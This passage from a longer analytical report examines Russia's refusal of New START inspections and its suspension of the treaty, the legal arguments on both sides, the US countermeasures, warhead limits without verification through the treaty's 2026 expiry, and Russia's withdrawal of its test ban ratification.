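The two sides had a chance to settle the travel problems in November 2022, when the BCC was due to meet in Cairo. The Arms Control Association reports that inspections were to be a main topic, and according to the State Department the agenda included everything Russia had asked to discuss. Russian delegates could still travel to Egypt without difficulty. Russia called off the meeting days before it was due to start. Ryabkov said the decision came from "the political level", and in early December Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that Russia could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine. Neither explanation concerned flights or visas.

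On 8 February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated, in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), that American restrictions had prevented Russian inspections. It also accused the United States of seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and of helping Ukraine try to strike the strategic bases that Americans now wanted to inspect. It said that any concession on New START would be inappropriate until Washington changed its policy towards Russia. From then on, visas and a clear flight path would not have been enough to bring American inspectors back.

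The attacks on strategic bases cannot explain the original refusal in August 2022, because Ukrainian drones first struck Engels, a base for Russian strategic bombers, that December. The ministry's August statement did not mention Ukraine. Russia could reasonably worry about admitting American officers to a base under attack, but the State Department pointed out that the treaty gave the host the means to keep an inspected facility safe.

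Some observers think that Russia acted for political reasons from the start. Knickmeyer (2023), in the Associated Press report *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*, wrote that Russia had halted inspections in August to protest American support for Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* quotes a similar judgement that Russia probably tried, and failed, to use the treaty as leverage to end that support. Inspections were useful as leverage because the United States wanted them back. On 1 September 2022 a White House spokesperson called their resumption "the first step", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

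The evidence for a political motive is much stronger for November than for August. In August Russia described specific problems, promised to lift the exemption once they were solved, and later agreed to a BCC meeting where the two sides could have discussed them. Russian officials could have had a real grievance that they expected to negotiate over, or the government could have already decided to keep inspectors out and wanted a reason that would not put it openly in breach of the treaty. In either case, Russia used limited obstacles to justify a complete refusal, and by November its own officials were giving other reasons. Flights and visas also cannot explain Russia's later decision to stop sending data and notifications, which required no travel.

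Several records that could settle the matter are not public. The most useful would be Russia's requests to transit countries and any replies, which would show whether those governments refused or did not answer. A list of the visas and aircraft clearances in force on 8 August 2022, and of the routes Washington considered viable, would test the American account. The notes the two governments exchanged between mid-2021 and August 2022 would show whether Russia asked for specific travel arrangements and whether the United States offered any before it announced its inspection.

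## Russia's suspension of New START and the US response

The Bilateral Consultative Commission last met in October 2021, according to Knickmeyer. A session planned for Cairo in November 2022 would have let the two governments discuss inspections in the commission for the first time in over a year. Russia called off the session and within three months had stopped carrying out any of the treaty's verification measures.

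### The missed session and the finding of noncompliance

Russia postponed the Cairo session four days before it was due to open on 29 November, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. Its Foreign Ministry blamed the "extremely negative situation" in relations with the United States. Ryabkov first called the decision a postponement and later a cancellation, the Arms Control Association reports. The Protocol allowed a delay of no more than 45 days from the proposed date, which gave the two sides until 13 January 2023. Russia refused Washington's request to set a new date.

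On 31 January the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing to host inspections and failing to hold the BCC session in time. The department also raised a concern about the warhead limit but did not accuse Russia of exceeding it. The Senate had made annual compliance reports a condition of approving New START in 2010. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie 2024) describes the January report as the first in which the department could not certify Russian compliance.

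Russia could cite the Protocol's exemption clause to defend its refusal of inspections. It cited no clause for missing the BCC session, and the State Department noted that the Protocol made no exception for poor relations. A senior official told the Wall Street Journal that Russia could easily remedy both violations. The department also judged that the violations did not threaten US national security. Parsie points out that the opposite judgement would have given the United States grounds to withdraw.

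Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, answered on 1 February that the United States was to blame, but said Russia intended to stay within the central limits and keep exchanging notifications and data. On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry ruled out further BCC sessions until American policy changed, but affirmed an "unwavering commitment" to the treaty. Russia stopped sending notifications less than three weeks later.

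### Putin's speech of 21 February

NATO's members had backed the American position in a joint statement on 3 February. Putin answered them in his annual address to parliament (Kremlin, 2023). He accused the West of being directly involved in Ukrainian attempts to strike Russia's strategic air bases, and said that NATO specialists had helped equip and update the drones used. He said that asking for inspections of Russian defence sites in the middle of such a confrontation "simply sounds insane".

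The best-known of these attacks were on the Engels air base in December 2022. Ukraine did not claim responsibility, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. The bombers at Engels can launch both conventional and nuclear missiles, and Russia was using such aircraft against Ukraine. The base was therefore a target in the war as well as a site open to inspection under New START, and Russia's objection to admitting American officers there was reasonable.

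This objection did not apply to most of Russia's other sites. Many of its missile and submarine bases are thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, and none had come under attack. Drone strikes on an air base would arguably have qualified even under the narrow American reading of the treaty's exemption clause, so Russia could have exempted Engels and opened the rest to inspection.

Putin had other objections to inspections, unrelated to the drones. He had recently ordered new land-based strategic weapons into service, and asked whether the Americans expected to "poke their nose there as well". He also said the United States had ignored or rejected Russia's repeated applications to inspect American sites. He did not name a site or a date, and according to the United States, Russia had not sent formal notice of an inspection for three years. He may have meant requests that Russian diplomats made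 during the confidential talks on restarting inspections.

Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but said it was not withdrawing. Both houses of parliament approved the suspension law the next day, and it took effect when he signed it on 28 February, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal. *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* (Bugos, 2023) reports that under the law only the president can decide to return to the treaty. On 28 February Russia also notified the United States of the suspension and stopped sending data and notifications. In March Washington proposed an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), which Russia rejected because it had suspended the treaty.

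### The conditions for return

Putin said that before Russia discussed the treaty again, it needed a clear idea of how to account for the British and French nuclear arsenals. He argued that by demanding Russian compliance, NATO had in effect asked to join the treaty. The Arms Control Association understood him to be demanding an end to American support for Ukraine as well. The Russian Foreign Ministry was less specific in a statement the same day, saying that Russia could reverse the suspension if Washington showed "political will" and made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation".

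The United States could not have met Russia's condition on British and French weapons by itself, since neither country belonged to New START. It could have cut its aid to Ukraine, but the Biden administration refused to link the two issues. Russia's call for de-escalation was so vague that no particular American step would have obliged it to return. The United States made specific demands of its own, asking Russia to host inspections, attend the Bilateral Consultative Commission and resume sending data and notifications.

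Parsie argues that Russia chose suspension to gain leverage over American policy on Ukraine. By staying in the treaty, it could offer to resume its obligations in exchange for concessions, which it could not do after withdrawing. Suspension also let Russia present itself as the more restrained party by promising to keep to the treaty's limits and blaming Washington for everything else.

### Russia's claim of a material breach

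Parsie reports that Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued that the treaty did not permit Russia's suspension because it has no suspension clause. However, general treaty law, set out mainly in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, allows a state to suspend a treaty on certain grounds even when the text is silent. Russia is a party to the convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, according to Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023). Washington nonetheless accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

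Under Article 60 of the convention, if one side materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend it. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the whole treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose.

Russia's strongest complaint about US compliance concerned American weapons that no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. The United States had altered 56 launch tubes for Trident submarine missiles and 41 B-52H bombers so that, by its account, they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia said it had no reliable way to confirm the conversions. By its count, the United States had excluded more than 100 weapons in total, including some that Russia said Washington had only renamed to take them out of the treaty.

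On 1 March 2023 the United States declared 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. If Russia was right that the 97 converted launchers and bombers should also count, the total was 897, or 12 per cent over the limit. If the 41 converted bombers also counted as deployed, the United States had 703 deployed missiles and bombers, three more than allowed. Its warhead total would have risen only from 1,419 to 1,460, because each bomber counts as one warhead.

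The U.S. State Department replied that it had shown Russia the conversion procedures and the converted weapons, as the treaty required. It had also agreed to extra voluntary measures for the Trident tubes. Russia could have sent inspectors to check the results, but had sent none since the pandemic began. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, pointed out that restoring the treaty in full would have allowed Russia to pursue this complaint.

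Russia's agreement to extend New START in February 2021 also weakens its case. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state loses the right to suspend a treaty over a breach if it knows the facts and then agrees that the treaty should continue. The United States had completed the conversions by early 2018, three years before the extension. Russia could reply that it had protested throughout and never accepted the conversions. But losing the right to suspend or end the treaty over them would not have stopped Russia from continuing to raise the complaint in the BCC.

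Russia also objected to American missile defences. When it signed New START, it declared that the treaty would remain viable only if the United States did not expand them. The preamble recognises a link between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty did not cap missile defences, so building more interceptors did not breach it. Putin also complained that the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which it did in 2002, eight years before Russia signed New START.

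### Russia's claim of changed circumstances

Russia also argued that American hostility amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows suspension on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

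The Russian Foreign Ministry based its argument on the treaty's preamble, which refers to mutual trust, cooperation and indivisible security. It said that Russia would not have signed without these principles, and that the United States had abandoned them by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat". Gottemoeller and Brown answered that American aid to Ukraine neither affected the basis of New START nor transformed the obligations under it. Russia still had to keep to the same caps, send the same data and admit the same number of inspectors. The war made inspections at Engels riskier, but a risk at a few bases does not radically transform a treaty that covers all of them.

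International courts have interpreted fundamental change of circumstances narrowly as a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams. The court accepted that politics in the region had changed profoundly since the treaty was signed, but found that the earlier political conditions were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose. Russia's position was somewhat stronger than Hungary's because New START's preamble mentioned the political relationship between the parties.

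Another rule in Article 62 is harder for Russia to overcome, because it bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation owed to another party to the treaty. Relations collapsed because Russia invaded Ukraine, and every state owes all others, including the United States, a duty not to commit aggression. Russia denies that the invasion was unlawful, but the UN General Assembly condemned it as aggression in March 2022 by 141 votes to five.

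The United States had a stronger case when it used the same doctrine to suspend the CFE Treaty later in 2023, because Russia's withdrawal and its war on another member were much more closely tied to that treaty.

### Suspension and the withdrawal clause

Russia had a simpler legal way out under the treaty's withdrawal clause. The clause required "extraordinary events" that were "related to the subject matter" of the treaty, as Johnson notes in *Sealing Pandora's Box* (2025), but the withdrawing state decided whether events qualified, so Russia would not have had to prove an American breach. It could have cited the drone attacks on its strategic bases, which plainly met the subject-matter requirement.

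Withdrawal required three months' notice and would have freed the United States from its obligations as well, whereas Russia's suspension took effect on the day of the notice. These differences would weaken any Russian argument that the right to leave the treaty includes a lesser right to pause it. The Vienna Convention also normally requires a state to announce a suspension at least three months in advance, except in cases of special urgency, and to seek a peaceful settlement if the other side objects. Russia had declared its commitment to the treaty less than three weeks before the notice, and it then turned down the emergency BCC session.

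Under Article 72 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a valid suspension releases both parties from performing the treaty, but they must not obstruct its resumption. *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, suggested that this rule was guiding Russian thinking. The Russian Foreign Ministry urged Washington not to take steps that might hinder the treaty's return. The convention sets no maximum length for a suspension. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student article in the Fordham International Law Journal, argues that the lack of a limit allowed Russia to undermine New START for years without formally leaving it.

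The American view that the suspension was invalid is the stronger one. Only Russia's allegation about converted weapons could have justified suspension, but Russia had agreed to extend the treaty with that dispute unresolved and had passed up the inspections that could have tested its claim. No court could rule on the matter because New START sent disputes only to the BCC. When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) repeated both of Russia's original grounds for suspension.

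### The American countermeasures

After confirming that Russia would not send the update on its forces due on 30 March 2023, the United States withheld its own. On 15 May it published its totals under the treaty's three central limits. According to the U.S. State Department, these totals were a small part of the base-by-base data that Russia would normally have received.

For three months after Russia stopped sending notifications, the United States kept sending its own. In late May the two governments talked, and Russia "refused to change their current course", a State Department official said in Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. On 1 June the United States stopped its notifications on the status and location of missiles and launchers and withdrew the visas and flight clearances of the Russian inspection teams. It also announced that it would not share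 telemetry from its missile launches.

The US decision to withhold telemetry differed legally from its other responses because it did not breach the treaty and therefore did not need to be justified as a countermeasure. Russia would not meet to agree on the year's exchange, and the State Department pointed out that the treaty did not oblige the United States to provide telemetry unilaterally.

The treaty required the United States to share data, send notifications and help with inspections, so withholding these needed a legal justification. Johnson considers the American measures "arguably legal", citing the accepted rules on countermeasures that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A countermeasure must be reversible, aimed at restoring compliance and proportionate to the breach it answers. Normally the injured state must also first ask the other to comply, give notice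 of its decision and offer to negotiate.

The American measures fit these rules well. Washington withheld roughly what Russia was withholding, warned Russia beforehand and promised to resume if Russia did. Withholding data would also have been lawful if Russia had validly suspended the treaty, because Article 72 would then have released the United States from sending it. The two theories differed over the central limits, which the United States considered still binding on Russia and Russia considered voluntary.

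Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the June measures would show Russia the benefits of compliance and ensure that it gained nothing from a treaty it refused to follow. Only the first aim can legally justify a countermeasure. The administration could have had both aims, and its offer to reverse the measures suggests that it did want to induce compliance.

### Whether the countermeasures worked

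The countermeasures did not achieve their stated aim of returning Russia to compliance. Johnson recounts that in December 2023 Russia rejected an American proposal to discuss nuclear risks and a framework to follow New START, citing the conflict in Ukraine. A year later it repeated that it would keep the central limits but, according to the U.S. State Department, declined to discuss American concerns about its compliance.

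The American countermeasures probably had little chance of success, because they withheld things Russia had already shown it could do without. Russia had not inspected an American base since the start of the pandemic, so losing visas and flight clearances had little effect at the time. Detailed data and notifications were more useful to Russian planners, but satellites and published American documents could replace some of that information. In return for restoring what it had withheld, the United States was asking Russia to give up its main source of pressure under the treaty. In exchange, Russia wanted a change in American policy on Ukraine, to which the United States had committed $69.2 billion in military aid by January 2025.

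The United States had also tried restraint, sending notifications from the end of February to June, but Russia did not resume its own. Although three months was a short trial, continuing indefinitely would have meant reporting each missile movement to a government that reported none of its own. Inspections and data exchanges had always been reciprocal, and Russia might have had less reason to accept them in a later treaty if it could get the information without sharing its own.

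The countermeasures may also have helped the administration defend the treaty at home. In May 2023 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to withdraw from New START and enlarge the American arsenal, according to Bugos. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American research group sceptical of arms control, criticised the administration for showing little concern about the end of inspections, when supporters of New START had called the gap in inspections dangerous in 2010. Withholding data let Washington respond while keeping the central limits. It also avoided suspending the treaty, which would have undercut Washington's argument that Russia remained legally bound.

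The case against the US measures is that they reduced transparency about American forces without giving the United States any new information about Russian ones. Russian planners lost a detailed picture of American forces and had more reason to assume the worst. Zisette argues in *Treaties in Limbo* that the American steps compounded the loss of transparency that Russia had started. Johnson argued that the United States should keep publishing its totals and giving notice of launches and major exercises after the treaty expired, partly to build goodwill for later agreements.

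The United States could more easily justify withholding the base-by-base data than stopping the notifications. Russia had just refused to provide the same data, and Washington softened the step by publishing its totals. The notifications were a larger loss because they allowed Russia to follow American forces from day to day, and stopping them brought no visible gain. The administration could have waited longer, or continued with a few notifications that revealed little and could have reassured Russia. But Russia bears most of the responsibility for the result, because it stopped first and refused every offer to restart.

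### What the two sides kept

By June 2023 the two governments were carrying out the following measures:

| Measure | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Central limits | Pledged to keep them | Pledged to keep them as long as Russia did |
| On-site inspections | Refused | Refused |
| Six-monthly data | Stopped | Stopped, except for published totals |
| Notifications of changes to forces | Stopped | Stopped |
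| Telemetry | Stopped | Stopped |
| BCC sessions | Refused | Willing to attend |
| Non-interference with satellites | No specific pledge when it suspended the treaty | Accepted as a continuing obligation |
| Launch notifications, 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |
| Notifications of major exercises, 1989 agreement | Continued | Continued |

Russia had promised to keep to the limits only until New START expired. When the treaty expired, the Russian Foreign Ministry declared that neither side was still bound by its obligations or by "symmetrical declarations" about them, TASS reported. Lavrov made a new, conditional pledge days later.

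The launch notifications rested on a separate agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in Moscow in May 1988. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. The two countries send these notices directly between their nuclear risk reduction centres. A 1989 agreement requires 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

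Both agreements were legally independent of New START, so Russia could suspend the treaty without affecting them. The war had also made advance notice more urgent, because radar operators might otherwise mistake a test launch for the start of an attack. In April 2023 Russia tested an intercontinental missile from Kapustin Yar, and about a week later the United States launched a Minuteman III from California. Announcing such tests does not require either side to admit foreign officers or disclose where it keeps its weapons. The notices also omit the number of warheads on deployed missiles, so neither side could use them to check whether the other was keeping to New START's limit of 1,550.

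## Warhead limits without verification, 2023 to 2026

Russia stopped sending data in February 2023. Its most recent declaration, for 1 September 2022, reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than New START allowed, on 540 deployed missiles and bombers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the last figures available under the treaty. For three years after February 2023, both governments said they were keeping to the limits, but neither could inspect the other's forces to check.

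### One warhead below the limit

Russia could have deployed another 160 missiles and bombers before reaching the limit of 700, and American satellites would probably have noticed the new silos, submarines or aircraft well before then. It had room for only one more warhead under the warhead limit, and it could have added that warhead inside a closed silo, out of the satellites' view.

Ordinary maintenance can change Russia's warhead count by dozens. Each Borei-class submarine has 16 missiles, and the table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) assumes four warheads on each. When a submarine unloads its missiles for a long overhaul, 64 warheads leave the count until it reloads. To stay under 1,550, Russia would have to take a similar number off other missiles before the submarine reloads. If it fell a few weeks behind, it would exceed the limit without having planned any build-up. Before 2023,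 the United States would have learned of such changes from notifications.

Better intelligence would not have solved the problem. Suppose that American analysts put the Russian total at 1,549 and that their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 warheads, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that the true number is above the limit of 1,550 is then 49 per cent. Cutting the standard deviation to 20 only lowers the chance to 48 per cent, because the best estimate is almost exactly at the limit. The chance that Russia is more than 100 warheads over is about 2 per cent with the larger error and almost zero with the smaller one.

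The United States declared about 1,420 warheads in the same period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. With a best estimate of 1,420 and a standard deviation of 50, the chance that the total exceeded the limit of 1,550 would be about 0.5 per cent. Russian analysts could therefore still be fairly sure that the United States was within the limit, even after losing access to American bases.

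### The State Department's findings

According to NTI, the U.S. State Department could not confirm in its annual reports covering 2022 to 2024 that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout each year, but it never detected a breakout. In the report covering 2024, the department judged with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times, which it called a serious compliance concern. The department did not publicly specify that number and put further details in a classified annex.

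The department's doubt about Russia's compliance with the warhead limit was a weaker finding than an accusation of cheating. The department had accused Russia outright of refusing inspections and withholding data, which it could observe. It doubted compliance with the warhead limit because Russia had been close to the limit in its last declaration and verification had since stopped. Either reason alone would have been less worrying. The department did not determine that Russia's noncompliance threatened US national security interests.

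Washington now relied on satellites and other national technical means, which were good enough to raise the suspicion that Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published on the day New START expired, cites the 2024 finding as evidence of how capable these means can be. But in that case they could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the limit.

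No US report on Russian compliance in 2025 appears to be public, although the Senate's conditions for approving New START made one due by 31 January 2026, five days before the treaty expired. Kristensen and colleagues still relied on the January 2025 report when they wrote in May 2026. The latest public American assessment therefore appears to stop at the end of 2024, leaving out the treaty's last thirteen months.

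In March 2026, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, published the first official estimate of Russia's arsenal in more than three decades. It estimated that Russia had 2,600 warheads intended for its strategic forces. That total includes warheads in storage, so it does not show whether Russia had more than 1,550 on its missiles and bombers.

### What outside analysts can tell

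Kristensen and colleagues conclude that Russia "appears to remain below the limits", but they estimate that it has 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596. Counting each of its about 54 operational bombers as one warhead, as New START did, brings the total to roughly 1,650, about 100 over the cap of 1,550.

That sum is weak evidence of a violation, because it rests on assumptions about how many warheads each type of missile carries. If Russia had put three warheads instead of four on each of the 112 Bulava missiles in its working Borei submarines, the total would fall to 1,538. The team also changed its mind about one regiment of old SS-18 missiles and now assumes it is active, which accounts for 30 warheads, five on each of six missiles. Each of these assumptions changes the total by far more than the one-warhead margin that Russia declared in 2022.

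Commercial satellites are much better at checking launchers than warheads. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that the last new Yars missile had gone into its silo at Kozelsk, south-west of Moscow. Images from March 2026 showed that construction had not begun at two of the silos there. Satellites can also track losses. Ukrainian drones destroyed an estimated seven Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, which would have taken seven warheads off Russia's treaty count, although the aircraft could carry many more.

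Kristensen and colleagues expect their confidence to fall over time because Russia makes changes each year that it does not report. The satellites also lost some legal protection when New START, which banned interfering with them, expired. Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five divisions of mobile missiles. Its official purpose is to hide the missiles' movements, but it may also be meant to blind spy satellites.

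### Putin's offer

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but he did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. He made the proposal conditional on the United States refraining from steps that would "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence", but did not define those steps. Some Russian officials have suggested that new American missile defences might affect Russia's willingness to keep the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), so Moscow could easily have used the condition to justify abandoning them.

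Lavrov said that the United States did not need to negotiate, only to state that it would not exceed the treaty's levels for a year. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the offer a serious departure from Russia's 2023 position, which tied strategic arms control to the war in Ukraine. She concludes that Russia valued the treaty too much to use it as leverage. Her argument holds only for the limits. Russia had never made its promise to respect them conditional on Ukraine, and in 2025 it offered nothing on inspections or data, the parts of the treaty it had used as leverage.

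Trump said in October that the proposal sounded "like a good idea to me", but Washington did not formally respond. Meanwhile, American specialists debated whether a limit without verification was worth having. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) sets out their arguments:

- Opponents doubted that Putin was making the offer in good faith, since it did not include verification.
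- They feared that one renewal would lead to another, and that the United States would be unable to add warheads in response to China's growing arsenal.
- Supporters answered that a year's pause would let Washington plan for China without having to deal with new Russian deployments at the same time.
- Some specialists wanted both governments to restart inspections and data exchanges before the treaty expired, which would have given an informal limit a reliable starting point.

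Supporters had the better case for a single year. Adding warheads to American land-based missiles would take several years, so a one-year pause would have caused little delay if preparations could continue. The United States could also expect to detect a large Russian violation by satellite, and had implied as much every year since 2023 by ruling one out. The opponents' case becomes stronger with each renewal, because the 2022 declaration becomes less useful as a starting point and a minor excess could grow over several years. Restarting inspections first would have answered much of this objection, but Russia had refused them since 2022 and gave no sign of relenting.

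### Expiry without an agreement

On 8 January 2026 the New York Times published an interview in which Trump said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement. American and Russian officials still discussed the limits in Abu Dhabi in the last hours before expiry. The news site Axios reported on 5 February that they had considered observing the limits informally for six months and returning to arms control negotiations. According to Liang, the Kremlin spokesman Peskov confirmed the discussions but US officials did not. The Federation of American Scientists notes that neither president had approved an arrangement, and that Axios did not say whether the arrangement would include verification.

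The treaty expired the same day. Trump wrote on social media that instead of extending it, American experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day, in Geneva, the US under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a new agreement would have to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and deal with the growth of China's arsenal. He added that the United States had non-deployed nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it.

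Hopes for an informal deal faded in less than two weeks. On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said of the reported understanding, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). He left the possibility open by adding that the matter was still in the president's hands. But in a statement after New START expired, he called the treaty a "bad deal" and said the United States had rejected the Kremlin's offer, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

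This left only Russia's conditional pledge of 11 February to stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Lavrov told parliament that he had reasons to believe Washington was in no hurry to exceed them, but the United States had made no similar pledge. Without inspections or detailed American data, Russia could not fully check whether the United States was staying within the limits.

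### How many warheads each side could add

Both countries keep strategic warheads in storage and have missiles that carry fewer warheads than they could. Moving stored warheads onto missiles and bombers, known as uploading, requires no new weapons. The table uses Knox's estimates for the United States and Russian figures derived from *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*.

| Where the warheads would go | Extra US warheads | Extra Russian warheads | Time needed | Would they count towards 1,550? |
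|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers and their bases | 480 | 386 | Days to weeks | No, except for one per bomber |
| Submarine missiles | 950 | 224 | Months (about six for the US fleet) | Yes |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 200 | Several years | Yes |
| Total | 1,830 | 810 | | |

The fastest way for either side to add weapons was to move hundreds of bombs and cruise missiles to its bomber bases. The treaty's counting rule for bombers allowed this without breaking the limit throughout the treaty's life. Expiry mattered mainly for missiles, to which the United States could add about 1,350 warheads and Russia about 420.

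The practical numbers are lower. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would add only 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, because fully loaded missiles leave commanders with fewer options. All 200 of Russia's extra warheads for land-based missiles would go on 40 SS-18s, which Russia is trying to retire. The present version of the SS-18 was first deployed in 1988. Its replacement, the Sarmat, had not entered service by March 2026, and made its first known successful flight in four years that May.

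Estimates of how many more warheads Russia could deploy also vary. Knox, using the Federation's 2025 figures, gives 1,114, about 300 more than the 2026 figures suggest. Citing a 2023 study, Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent, but their 2026 totals of 1,796 deployed and 810 stored strategic warheads imply an increase of about 45 per cent. Some analysts quoted by Knox put Russia's potential thousands of warheads higher, arguing that Russia is secretive and can produce warheads quickly.

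The United States has more stored warheads to add than Russia, but that may not decide the outcome of a longer arms race. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, told the Senate on 3 February that Russia could sprint ahead if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began deploying stored warheads. Knox points to Russia's larger warhead industry, which an American intelligence chief said in 2019 could process thousands of warheads a year, while the United States will miss its target of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030. But the war has strained Russian industry, and Russia has been loading only about two missiles a year into its silos at Kozelsk.

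### Whether either side has begun

There is no public sign of a large upload by either country, although each has either made one easier to begin or expanded its forces slightly. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February 2026, the same number that Knox reports for the previous year. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million towards reopening the submarine launch tubes that the United States converted under New START, for work after 1 March 2026. The Air Force has said that, if ordered, it could put more warheads on its land-based missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

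In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its stored ones, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Russia's condition for keeping the limits was apparently still being met at that time.

The estimate of Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,718 in the 2025 survey to 1,796 in the 2026 survey. Submarine warheads account for 64 of the 78 added, the number one more Borei submarine would carry. The increase looks more like the arrival of a new submarine than a decision to load more warheads on existing missiles. But Russia would have needed to remove warheads elsewhere to stay within the limit, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

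Public estimates are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Knox takes her figures from the Federation of American Scientists, and two of the Federation's researchers write SIPRI's annual chapter on the subject, most recently *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026). Kristensen and colleagues warn that analysts and governments can repeat each other's numbers. A mistake in one team's assumptions about Russian missiles could therefore appear in several well-known sources.

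### The Shenzhen declaration

On 20 October 2026 Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia saw no preconditions for resuming arms control dialogue with the United States, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

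Trump, Xi and Putin did not say when this dialogue would start. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they also announced no negotiations on reducing their arsenals, which Trump has sought since his first term and China has consistently rejected because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

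Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, points out in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the three governments had promised more before the war. In January 2022 they joined Britain and France in a statement that contained the same sentence about nuclear war but also declared a wish to work towards disarmament. He adds that the five countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

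The day after the summit, Ryabkov said the declaration might become "a certain starting point" but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported. He ruled out an early start to formal talks, whether with the United States alone or with China as well. He also said it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant. Putin's original offer covered only the year after New START expired, and Russia is due to consider in 2027 whether to keep observing the limits.

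## Russia's withdrawal of its test ban ratification

Eight months after suspending New START, Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). It gave up a legal commitment but promised to keep its monitoring stations running, and repeated that it would not be the first to resume testing. Under New START, by contrast, Russia had stopped verification but promised to keep to the treaty's limits.

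### Why the treaty is not in force

The CTBT cannot take effect until 44 specified states ratify it, so any one of them can hold it up indefinitely. Russia was the 29th of the 44 to ratify, in 2000, according to the CTBTO's *Russian Federation ratifies Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. By 2023 eight ratifications were missing, and three of those states, India, North Korea and Pakistan, had not even signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and opponents there doubted that anyone could verify or enforce it, according to the Lieber Institute's *An Assessment of Russia’s Withdrawal from the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2024), by Ted Richard, a US military lawyer.

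American ratification would probably not have brought the treaty into force. Starchak (2023) argues in *Russia’s Withdrawal From the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Is an Own Goal* that the other seven holdouts would have been unlikely to follow. India and Pakistan pay more attention to each other than to Washington. China carried out only 45 tests before it signed, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and is now expanding its arsenal.

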